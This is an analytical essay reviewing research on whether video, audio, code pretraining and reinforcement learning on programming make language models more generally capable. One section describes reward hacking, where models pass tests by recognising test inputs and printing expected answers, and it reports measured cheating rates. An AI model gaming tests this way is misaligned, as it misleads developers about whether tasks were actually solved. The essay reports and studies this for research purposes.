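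Runway, which sells video-generation software, bets that a model can learn most of what it needs by watching video. Germanidis, the company's co-chief executive, calls video data "practically infinite" and robot data limited in *Runway*, an essay in a newsletter that the company sponsors. Runway pretrains one general model on video and then adapts it to different uses, much as developers do with language models. In September 2026 it presented Praxis-1, a version for controlling robots, which customers train further on their own machines.

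The essay compares this to babies, who learn by watching long before they can read. But the babies it describes watch, clumsily try it themselves and watch again. That fits De Witte's view at least as well, because the trying supplies the actions. The essay's other example is a bow tie, which its co-author couldn't learn to tie from written instructions. Germanidis and poolside agree that language compresses experience, but disagree about whether the lost detail matters. It clearly matters for tying a bow tie, but that doesn't show that it matters for drafting a contract.

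Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who founded World Labs in 2024, makes the broadest version of the case. In her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025), she argues that AI needs "spatial intelligence", the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space, and that people rely on it for creative and scientific work as well as for movement. She wants world models that generate consistent worlds, accept many kinds of input and respond to actions. World Labs' system Marble creates a consistent 3D scene from a written description. 蒋 says Marble is still essentially a generator of 3D video, with no agent that foresees the results of its choices. Germanidis reports that the chip designer AMD has agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion. That price reflects expected sales in fields such as games and robotics, and is weak evidence on whether spatial intelligence leads to general intelligence.

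### Is sound more than a way to talk to a model?

Audio gets much less attention from the people who argue for multimodal training. LeCun counted only the optic nerve in his calculation, and Hassabis didn't mention sound in his examples of what words leave out. Peebles thought video "and maybe audio" would be enough to build an accurate model of a basketball game. He doubted that other kinds of data would make a model less intelligent, but thought they might add little once it had mastered video and audio, and he called the question open. Albergotti says more definitely that an AI with a physical understanding of the world would need auditory as well as visual training material. Hendrycks and colleagues give hearing a tenth of their score for general intelligence, which makes audio part of the goal but doesn't show that it helps a model with the other nine tenths.

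In practice, most developers want audio mainly as an interface. ChatGPT's speech feature lets people talk to GPT, and Hassabis wants an assistant that accompanies people on glasses or a phone. Such a system could turn speech into text, reason in text and read out the answer, but it would miss anything the transcript left out, such as sarcasm or the rattle of a failing engine in the background. That loss is serious for some jobs, including a mechanic's.

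The volume argument also works badly for sound. Speech recorded at 16,000 two-byte samples a second takes up 32 kilobytes a second, or about $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ bytes over 16,000 hours. That is less than a sixtieth of LeCun's figure for the eyes. Yet most children learn to talk mainly through their ears, so we can infer almost nothing from the number of bytes about how much a child gets from them.

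### Doubts about both strategies

Some researchers doubt that either more code or more video will produce general intelligence. In 蒋's article, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says that people's world models do much more than predict what happens next. People reason about causes at several levels, consider hypothetical cases and model what others are thinking, and he doubts that enlarging today's world models will reproduce all this. Melanie Mitchell emphasizes that current systems don't know what they know or how uncertain their predictions are. Gary Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Sir Demis Hassabis becomes the latest to say*, he counts Hassabis as a convert to the view that ChatGPT is a dead end, but Hassabis rejected that view when speaking to Kantrowitz.

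François Chollet's objection follows from his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. He thinks a developer can get a system to perform well at almost any task with enough training data, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Transformer compares its reporter, who needed 50 supervised hours behind the wheel to get a licence in Florida, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered over 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. Even at 40 miles an hour, the reporter would have driven only 2,000 miles, a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's distance on real roads. Waymo's cars have cameras and other sensors, so sensory data alone hasn't made them efficient learners. LeCun can reply that the reporter already had years of experience of moving objects, and that a world model should provide this.

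Chollet's doubts about language models also look weaker than they did in early 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard harness, is a real advance on a test his own foundation designed. It doesn't settle his question, because a system could reach that score after far more training than any person has had.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, object to relying on human data of any kind. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that models which imitate people will run out of useful examples, and that agents should learn mostly from the results of their own actions over months or years. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. They partly agree with the software developers, because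 an agent that writes programs and sees whether they work is learning from experience. But Silver and Sutton want a broader range of rewards, drawn from the world at large, so that a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. Developers find such feedback much harder to use than a test that passes or fails.

Benjamin Spiegel's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, accepts that a general system must handle physical problems such as repairing a car or untying a knot. But he doesn't think developers will build one by training on text, images and sound and joining the results. He thinks this divides the world in advance by file type, whereas a person's idea of a knot draws on seeing, touching and talking about knots all at once. He would start with an agent that acts in an environment and let it develop its own ways of handling pictures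 and words. The argument is mostly conceptual, since nobody has built a general system this way to compare with existing ones. Natively multimodal models partly address his objection by processing every kind of token in one network, although developers still decide beforehand how to cut pictures and sound into tokens.

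## Does reading code make a language model better at other things?

In December 2022, Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot tried to trace where ChatGPT and the GPT-3.5 models behind it got their abilities. They conjectured that code in the pretraining data was at least partly responsible for the improvement over earlier versions of GPT-3. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) recount in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the conjecture covered chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps, and the ability to connect distant parts of a text. The guess was reasonable, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it, because OpenAI changed other things between versions and didn't publish its training data.

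Comparing released models can't establish whether training on code improves other abilities, as Meta's Llama models show. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that code made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, which was a much better model. But Meta also trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, against 2 trillion for Llama 2. Code therefore rose from 90 billion tokens to about 2.6 trillion, while everything else rose from 1.9 trillion to about 12.4 trillion. Llama 3 could have been better because of the code, or because it had more than six times as much other text.

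Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama share an architecture, but Code Llama is Llama 2 trained further on code, so it has had more training as well as more code. Comparisons of this kind have also given conflicting results. Kim and colleagues found that models whose training included code were better at keeping track of objects in a story, while Coda-Forno and colleagues found no improvement on tasks borrowed from cognitive psychology. To isolate the effect of code, researchers have to train the models themselves.

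### An early experiment

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) pretrained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on text and Python code. They compared it with two existing PanGu models trained only on text, one the same size and one five times larger.

| Test | Text only, 2.6B | Text only, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4% | 45.5% | 40.9% |
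| Chinese law examination | 27.0% | 27.0% | 28.7% |
| School science | 45.9% | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| Analogies | 32.2% | 35.5% | 36.1% |

Ma and colleagues concluded that code improves general reasoning, and that adding it may help more than making the model larger. The table only weakly supports this. The logic scores correspond to 8, 10 and 9 right answers out of 22, so the model with code beat its text-only counterpart by one question. On school science, the gap is 0.1 percentage points.

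Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5 billion, and that some training settings differed. The extra training alone might explain gains this small.

Ma and colleagues also tried adding code later, during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from examples of instructions and good answers. With programming examples added, the smaller text-only model answered one more logic question correctly and gained 0.9 points on law, but it lost 1.0 point on science and 1.8 on analogies. The added code seems to have had no general effect, good or bad.

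### Replacing text with code, or adding code to it

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of text and wants to train on a mixture that is 20% code. One way is to take out some of the text, leaving 80 billion tokens of text and 20 billion of code. Petty and colleagues call this the competitive design. In their additive design, the developer keeps all 100 billion tokens of text and adds 25 billion tokens of code, which is 20% of the new total of 125 billion. If $m$ is the share of code, the additive total is

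$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{text}}}{1-m}$$

The competitive design shows whether a token of code helps a model more than the token of text it replaces, which is what a developer with a fixed computing budget needs to know. If a score falls, though, the cause may be that the model was trained on less text. The additive design rules out that explanation, and it suits a developer who has run out of good text but still has plenty of code. However, it also gives the model 25% more training, so Petty and colleagues trained further models on text alone with the larger totals. In the example, that means comparing a model trained on the additive mixture with one trained on 125 billion tokens of text.

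Their models were small, with 374 million parameters, and started from 132 billion tokens of text. The share of code went up to 90% in the competitive design and 50% in the additive one. They trained each mixture five times from different random starting points to distinguish real effects from chance.

Code helped most when the answer had to be in a formal notation. In one task, the model turns sentences into logical formulas, so "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes something like eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake). The hard cases put a familiar grammatical structure in a position where the model hasn't seen it before. On these, a line fitted to the results rises by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code in the competitive design, and by 16.5 in the additive design. The additive mixtures stopped at 50% code, so the fitted rise over the tested range was about 8 points. Multi-digit arithmetic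 also improved, and in the competitive design it was best at 40% to 50% code.

The models got worse at tasks that depend on language or on facts about the world. These included identifying what "pyre" and "antipyretic" have in common, working out whether an indirect reply means yes or no, and answering general-knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. Scores also fell in the additive design, where the models were trained on just as much prose as before, so missing prose can't be the whole explanation. Petty and colleagues suggest that the proportion of prose may matter as well as the amount.

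The models also got worse at turning active English sentences into passive ones. This counts against the idea that code teaches a general skill of combining familiar parts in new ways, because that task tests the same skill as the task with logical formulas. Code seems to have helped only when the output looked somewhat like code.

Petty and colleagues tested the overall effect of code on BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, by comparing their results with those they got after randomly shuffling the code shares. For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, code widened the differences between tasks and improved results on the tasks that gained most, but the change in the average wasn't statistically significant. Their conclusion that code helps "on balance" is therefore a little stronger than this result supports.

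### What counts as code?

Aryabumi and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, got more favourable results from a larger set of experiments. They pretrained 64 models, each with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In their best recipe, a model trained first on equal parts text and code, then on text with a little code. That model beat a text-only one by 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and by about 4% on questions of fact. These gains are relative, so an 8.2% gain would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

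The improvement in reasoning is somewhat smaller, about 5.6%, when calculated from the paper's other figures. A model trained on half text and half code throughout beat the text-only model by 3.2%, and the best recipe beat the half-code model by 2.3%. The recipes ranked in much the same order at both model sizes. VentureBeat's *Code in pre training data improves LLMs performance at non coding tasks* quotes the researchers' belief that the findings should hold for larger models too.

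But some of what they counted as code isn't programming. One group of models started from code that was one-fifth markup, such as HTML and Markdown, and a Markdown file can be almost entirely ordinary prose. They also trained models only on code and varied the kind. Replacing 15% of the code with GitHub issues, programmers' discussion threads and notebooks raised reasoning performance by 6.3%, while replacing 10% with synthetic Python problems that had verified solutions raised it by 9%. The discussion threads, at least, contain many explanations, and a model otherwise trained only on code might have benefited from explanations of any kind.

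Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to separate pure code from material that mixes code with prose. They defined pure code as programs and functions without the surrounding explanations, and put mixed material, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages, in its own category. Then they trained models with and without the pure code. They kept the mixed material in both cases, and replaced the pure code they removed with more of all the remaining data to keep the total number of tokens the same.

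The models trained with pure code were much better at programming, but in the main comparison they scored 14.38% lower on mathematics and a little over 2% lower on two tests of common sense, PIQA and HellaSwag. Zhao and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers credited code with an effect that came from text combining code, mathematics and explanation.

Their definition is an improvement, but the mathematics result doesn't show that code damages reasoning. When they took out the pure code, they replaced it partly with more mathematics, so it isn't surprising that the model got better at mathematics. The result matters to a developer who has to divide up a fixed budget, but the small losses on common sense are better evidence about general ability.

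There are also reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Zhao and colleagues assembled about 10 trillion tokens, but they describe training runs of 24,000 steps with 2,048 sequences each. Covering the whole collection would require sequences of about 200,000 tokens, so their models were almost certainly trained on only a small part of it. In the main comparison, the model with code did 47% worse on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but in all four of the other model variants they trained, the model with code did better on it. Their appendix also gives two different models identical overall scores in four out of five categories, which is presumably a copying error. Still, the models without pure code had the higher overall mathematics score in all four of those variants, by between about 3% and 25%, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the figure of 14.38%.

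If code helps because it is structured, other structured text should help too. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training a small classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then using it to select the passages in their mathematics collection that looked most like code. These passages were full of indentation and explicit steps. Replacing some of the ordinary mathematics with them, while keeping the total amount of mathematics the same, raised mathematics scores by 17.56% on average and lowered programming scores by only about 1%. Scores on easy word problems fell by 6.29%. The selected passages were also about five times as long as those in a standard set of mathematics problems and had more derivation steps, so the models may have benefited from the more thorough reasoning rather than the layout.

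Other experiments also suggest that code isn't the only material with this effect. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports that including worked reasoning in pretraining produced an average gain of 19%, and that fine-tuning on more of it later couldn't fully make up for leaving it out. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), starting with a small amount of abstract, rule-generated data helped models of up to 1.3 billion parameters learn faster and better from the language, code and mathematics that followed. More of the abstract data didn't always help.

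All this weakens the claim that programs are special. Code is still a reasonable choice of training data, because there is far more of it than carefully worked mathematics, and a developer who wants a model that can program has to include it anyway.

### Why might code help?

People who think code improves reasoning have suggested several reasons. Programs have an explicit structure, such as loops with a clear beginning and end, and are less ambiguous than prose. A program may use a name defined hundreds of lines earlier, so predicting code could teach a model to connect distant parts of a text. The values of variables also change as a program runs, so predicting code might teach a model to keep track of a changing situation. If $x$ is 3 and the next line adds 2 to it, a reader has to track that change to know that a later line that prints $x$ will print 5.

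Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for the features of code that matter by disrupting them one at a time. They took 120,000 programming instructions with answers in ten programming languages and made versions with damaged or rewritten answers. They then fine-tuned models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each version, for a total of 3,331 experiments.

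The first experiment tested whether undamaged code helped at all. It compared no fine-tuning, fine-tuning on prose, fine-tuning on code, and fine-tuning on an equal mixture of prose and code. One of the two conditions with code came first on 64% of the language tasks, compared with the 50% expected if the choice of condition made no difference. The figure for mathematics and code understanding was 86%, which is much more convincing.

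Explicit structure was the best supported of the proposed explanations. Changes to the layout, such as deleting all the spaces, generally hurt performance more than changes to the meaning, such as renaming the variables or shuffling the comments. The gap was widest for mathematics and code. But flowcharts and pseudocode, which keeps the outline of a program without its exact syntax, often worked as well as real code on tasks other than writing programs. The same procedure written as a numbered list in plain English generally did worst. Models seem to benefit from a visible outline of the steps, and a program is one way to provide it.

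Waheed and colleagues didn't set out to test the ambiguity explanation separately, but their results mostly count against it. Pseudocode did about as well as code, even though it leaves out details that a program has to state. Code with nonsensical comments, or translated into an invented language, often did little worse than the original. If models learned to reason from the precision of code, these changes should have hurt performance more. The poor results for steps written in English fit the ambiguity explanation, but they fit the structure explanation equally well.

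The study provides little evidence about the role of distant connections or changing values. Renaming every "counter" in a program to "var_3" preserves the connection between the variable's definition and its later uses, and the variable still takes the same values in the same order. A proper test would have to break those connections while leaving the layout alone. The best evidence for this kind of explanation is still Kim and colleagues' comparison of how well models keep track of objects, but it has the usual problem that the released models differed in other ways.

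An additional test by Petty and colleagues suggests that pretraining on code can teach models more than formatting. Models trained on more code were better at identifying each noun's role, such as who ate and what was eaten. They were mostly no better at balancing brackets, although the researchers had suspected that code helped with logical formulas only by teaching this skill.

Reading code may help a model use tools mainly by teaching it formatting. To use a tool, an agent usually has to write a short request with braces, quotation marks and colons. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that a model whose pretraining is 65% code writes such requests naturally, because these patterns are very common in code and rare in prose. That is useful to anyone who builds agents, but it is very different from better reasoning.

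All of Waheed and colleagues' findings come from models that had already finished pretraining, which now includes a good deal of code. Their experiments show which features of a few more examples make a difference to such models, but a model could learn something quite different from its first trillion tokens.

### Some code or mostly code?

Aryabumi and colleagues ran the clearest test of how much code is best, training six models from scratch on different proportions of code and text. Each model had 470 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, so more code meant less text. The changes below are relative to the model trained without code.

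| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | roughly maintained | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Reasoning improved by at most 3.4%, which would raise a score of 50 to 51.7. Raising the share of code above 25% brought no further improvement, and knowledge got worse from the start. Only programming kept improving up to 100% code, where the model scored 2.6 times as high as it did with 25%. Zhao and colleagues put the usual share of code in the training data of general-purpose models at about 10% to 30%, so most developers are already close to the best share in this experiment.

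Common sense about everyday objects and events also seems to suffer. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, a higher share of code went with lower scores on HellaSwag (a correlation of −0.94) and PIQA (−0.77), the two tests on which Zhao and colleagues also found losses. PIQA tests practical knowledge, such as which object would do a job. Scores for social reasoning rose with the share of code, but a correlation of 0.51 over only nine mixtures could easily be chance. These correlations measure how consistently scores changed with the share of code, not by how much. The mixtures with more code also tended to contain less web text, which may be where a model picks up this kind of knowledge.

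A large share of code does less harm if the text comes afterwards. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model on 200 billion tokens of code and markup, then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. Although more than half of its training data was code, it scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than the text-only model. Its reasoning score was also slightly higher than that of the model that started with half code, though that model did better on world knowledge. Code was useful at the end of pretraining too. A final stage of high-quality data improved reasoning by 3.6% when a fifth of the data was code, but brought no improvement without code.

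Waheed and colleagues found that higher shares of code generally improved performance on most tasks during fine-tuning, when a model has already been trained on prose. So the damage in the table probably comes mostly from too little prose rather than too much code, although the additive results of Petty and colleagues suggest that this doesn't fully explain it.

The effect of code on much larger models is less clear. Aryabumi and colleagues saw similar benefits at 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters, but the leading models are about a hundred times larger. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) examines the reverse question, whether prose makes a model better at code, and gives some reason for caution. Prose helped small models when code was scarce. Once the models were larger or had more code to learn from, prose hurt performance, and pure code gave the best results. If the benefit of code to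 reasoning follows the same pattern, it would shrink as developers enlarge their models and collect more good reasoning text, but nobody has shown that it does.

The evidence therefore supports including some code in pretraining, with an expected gain in reasoning of between zero and 9%, depending on the recipe and on what counts as code. It doesn't support training a model mainly on code to make it generally capable, since even the successful recipe with more than half code needed 180 billion tokens of prose afterwards. Poolside and Anthropic would have to change little in their position to accept this, because they put most of their hopes in reinforcement learning, which none of these experiments included.

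## Do skills learned by practising programming carry over to other fields?

Poolside expects the reasoning a model learns by practising programming to be useful in every field. In tests so far, whether it helps has depended heavily on the field.

### How a model learns from running its programs

The training system gives the model a task, such as a bug to fix, in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no damage. The model makes several separate attempts, often eight or sixteen. During each attempt, it may run its code, read the error messages and change the program. The system then tests the result and gives it a score, for example 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

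A score of 1 means little if the task was so easy that every attempt earned it. Many developers therefore use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If attempt $i$ scores $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The training program then makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, with a limit on the size of each update. The updated model tries more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

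If all eight attempts at a task pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If each attempt passes with probability $q$, the probability of this is $q^8 + (1-q)^8$. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) puts it at 43% for a model that passes 10% of the time and 66% for one that passes 5% of the time. For a model that passes half the time, it is less than 1%.

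Training tasks must be neither trivial nor impossible for the model being trained. To prepare the training data for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a weak model and a strong one try each task 16 times. They removed tasks that the weak model solved at least 15 times and tasks that the strong one never solved. They also removed any task on which the weak model did better than the strong one, since that usually meant the recorded answer was wrong.

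Partial credit makes hard tasks more useful for training. Mehta and colleagues score a program 0.25 if it passes 3 of 12 new checks, so the training system can still rank eight failed attempts. But they set the score to zero if the program breaks anything that worked before, because otherwise the model could break old features to get new ones working.

Practising programming takes a large supply of tasks, and in *Absolute Zero* (2025) the model makes up its own. It proposes small programs and inputs, a computer runs them to check that they work and give the same output every time, and the model practises on the ones that pass.

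### Learning to use an error message

In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models on competitive programming problems. The model had up to three tries at each problem. After a failed try, it was told which of a few public tests had failed and could revise its program. The final score was +1 if the program passed all of a larger set of private tests and −1 if it failed any, with a small penalty for a reply without valid code. The algorithm compared each score with a learned estimate of the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean score.

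| Model | Solved within 3 tries, before → after | Solved by one of 10 programs picked from 100 tries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 10.5% → 16.0% | 24.8% → 28.7% |
| 70 billion parameters | 27.5% → 40.1% | 50.3% → 54.5% |

Before training, the models got almost no benefit from the feedback. The smaller one solved 11.8% of the problems with three independent tries and 10.5% when it could see what had gone wrong. After training, it solved 9.7% with independent tries and 16.0% with feedback, so all its improvement came from revising. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the real test results with those of an unrelated program, the trained models became much worse at repairing their mistakes. The models had evidently learned to use the feedback and weren't just making more varied guesses.

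This habit might be useful outside programming. It carried over to two other collections of programming problems, but Gehring and colleagues didn't test it on anything else. The plain-language summary of *RLEF* for a 2025 conference concludes that developers should use reinforcement learning on the fields where their models will be used, which is quite different from poolside's lesson.

The results in the table also fit a common objection to reinforcement learning, which is that it may mostly make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The larger model gained 12.6 points with three tries but only 4.2 with a hundred. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its tries has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. Training that raises the 5% to 50% therefore helps a lot when the model gets one try, but hardly at all when it gets 64. If the training also makes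 the model's attempts more alike, the model may no longer solve some problems it used to solve occasionally.

Cheng and colleagues found evidence that reinforcement learning sometimes only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve, and sometimes lets it solve new ones. On a mathematics competition, their trained 7-billion-parameter model lost its lead over the original when each had 64 tries, but their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead however many tries both had. On logic-grid puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, training expanded what models of both sizes could solve. They suggest that reinforcement learning brings out existing knowledge in subjects that pretraining covered well and teaches new skills in subjects it covered badly. Greater reliability is still valuable, since most users ask once and can't check 64 answers. But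 if practice at code mainly brings out what a model already knows, its benefits in another field will be limited by what pretraining taught the model about that field.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A model trained to pass tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, if it can see the tests, it can write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Gehring and colleagues kept their private tests hidden partly for this reason. Hidden tests can still miss bugs, however.

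*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measures how often models cheat when the tests contradict the instructions, so that an honest solution fails. After ordinary reinforcement learning on code, one model cheated on 0.5% of short programming problems and another on 6.4%. After training that deliberately rewarded cheating, the rates were 52% and 13%. On tasks from larger projects, both models cheated less often after ordinary training than before it. These results suggest that most of the danger of models learning to cheat comes from faulty training tasks, and that developers can reduce it by writing better ones.

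Faulty tasks may be hard to find, though. Rewarding cheating made the models worse on the larger projects, but it also made them better at solving the short problems honestly once the researchers had corrected the tests. An improvement in honest performance therefore doesn't show that the training tasks are sound.

### Mathematics and logic

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to fix reported problems in open-source software. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. Nearly three quarters of that improvement was in how the model wrote down its answers. The original model often gave the right answer in the wrong format, and it scored 70.9% when Wei and colleagues accepted another common format. The result is therefore weaker support for poolside than the full improvement would suggest.

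After reinforcement learning, the model's score for predicting what a program will output rose from 61.9% to 75.5%, but this is still a programming skill. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, rose only from 86.49% to 86.82%. A version trained to imitate worked solutions, with some general material mixed in, fell to 85.26% on MMLU, so reinforcement learning at least seems less likely to damage a model's other abilities.

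*SWE-RL* rewarded the model for how closely the text of its fix matched a human developer's, so it too didn't use execution feedback. Any transfer came from practice at repairing software, and the result doesn't show whether running the tests would have taught the model more.

We also need to know whether practising something other than code would have worked as well. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, with no separate training on code. The table shows each copy's accuracy after training.

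| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (at the start) | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| Logic | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% |

The model's mathematics scores rose by at least 18 points whatever it practised. Its scores on logic problems, in which it works out who is lying, rose a lot only when it practised those problems. A rise in mathematics scores after training on code is therefore weak evidence that code teaches anything special, since training on the logic problems has much the same effect.

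The science scores are a reason to be cautious about calling all of this reasoning. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at around 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. It still scored below chance after practising mathematics or logic. Some of what Yang and colleagues count as transfer is probably the model learning to finish its answer in the required form.

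Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern across six fields, including code, in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Scores in mathematics, code and science readily improved when the models trained on other fields, more on easy tests than on hard ones. Scores on logic puzzles and questions about tables improved mostly with training on those tasks themselves. The same was true of predicting a program's output or input without running it, a task modelled on a training set called CodeI/O. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that CodeI/O has models reason through such predictions in ordinary language, so that they learn the logic without the syntax. If practice at writing programs does little to improve these predictions in a smaller model, we shouldn't expect it to help much in less closely related fields.

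Skills seem to transfer better from mathematics to code than from code to mathematics. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports this for models that learn to pick the best of several answers. Training on mathematics improved their choices between programs, while training on code gave only small and unstable gains in mathematics. One suggested reason is that unit tests are a noisier signal than a symbolic check of a mathematical answer. The result weakens the case for the software-first strategy, because it suggests that a developer training a model on a single subject might do better with mathematics.

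Starting from a more capable model doesn't obviously help. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that practising code improved most of the other scores of a model that already followed instructions well. But in *ROSS* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model learned from its own earlier attempts at programming, and its scores on three mathematics contests changed by −1.8, +1.6 and +2.7 points. Two of the contests were editions of AIME, which has 30 questions, so the changes on those two amount to about half a question each.

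### Law, medicine and judgement

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on code carries over to fields where reasoning follows less of a fixed pattern. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 programming problems, another on 40,000 mathematics problems and a third on 40,000 questions from other subjects. Then they tested all three on mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. The copy trained on code improved at code but got significantly worse at the knowledge-intensive tasks.

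They also examined 18 models that other developers had released. On average, those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on the knowledge-intensive tasks.

These averages hide very large differences. The 7-billion-parameter model from *Absolute Zero* improved by 30 points at programming and fell by 23 points on everything else. The 14-billion-parameter version, trained the same way, improved by about 25 points at programming and 24 elsewhere. Hu and colleagues use the smaller model to illustrate their conclusion but don't discuss how badly the larger one fits it. Swings this large might reflect answer formats as much as reasoning, as they did in *SWE-RL*.

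Their controlled experiment is better evidence, but it used a very small model. When they repeated the mathematics training with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it improved by 1.4 points outside mathematics, compared with 6.5 points within it. So practising one subject doesn't have to damage the others. The results do show fairly well that practising code doesn't produce useful gains in these fields. This makes sense because many questions about medicine depend on facts, such as how two drugs interact, that a model can't learn by fixing software.

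Whether coding skills carry over to judgement, writing and vision remains largely untested. A legal question with a recorded answer tests part of a lawyer's judgement, but not the part needed to decide whether a client should settle. None of these experiments measured whether practice at code makes a model write better essays or understand photographs better. A model that practises only on text gets no new information about what things look like, so any improvement in vision would have to come from reasoning better about what it can already see.

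### Habits that help with long tasks

The experiments so far mostly used short questions, where planning and checking matter less. Coding agents now work for hours, which may teach them habits that a multiple-choice test would not measure. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning raised one model's average number of turns per task from 50 to 130.

Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained a large open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The model improved on all six sets of harder tasks they tested. On one set, which requires adding new features to existing software, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On another, which requires building complete systems that may take hours, it went from 1 success in 20 to 5 in 20.

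Most of the original model's failures on the feature tasks were near misses, with the typical failed attempt passing 86% of the tests for the new behaviour. In one case it built nearly everything but failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them where the instructions said. In another task, the trained model had to write a program that decompresses files, with no existing tool to check against, so it first wrote a compressor and confirmed that compressing a file and then decompressing it gave back the original.

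Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge. That is plausible, and an accountant needs the same habit. But they chose their examples from tasks the trained model had newly solved, which makes its habits look better than they are on average. Surge also built the training tasks, so it has an interest in showing that they work. More importantly, all six tests were agentic coding tests. Some covered science, hardware and media, but the agent still worked by typing commands.

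Surge's researchers have also tested whether training on other work improves programming. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and planning schedules. Its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, although none of the training tasks involved software. After training, it ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before.

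This is good evidence that habits can carry over between quite different kinds of work, but it doesn't favour starting with code. If office work improves programming, what helps may be practice on long tasks with many requirements, and code is only one source of those. Part of the improvement may not have come from reinforcement learning, because the model first learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6. Ritchie and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis. Poolside most needs the opposite experiment, in which a model practises only software and is then tested on office work, but neither group at Surge ran it.

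Some evidence suggests that using feedback is a general skill. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), models practised solving mathematics problems over several turns, with comments from a teacher. They then made better use of comments when writing programs, although their first answers were no better than before. The researchers also trained models on code and tested them on mathematics, and concluded that the skill transfers between fields. Both fields have definite right answers, so we still don't know whether the skill would help a model respond to subjective feedback, such as an editor's comment that a paragraph is dull.

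### Fields without an automatic check

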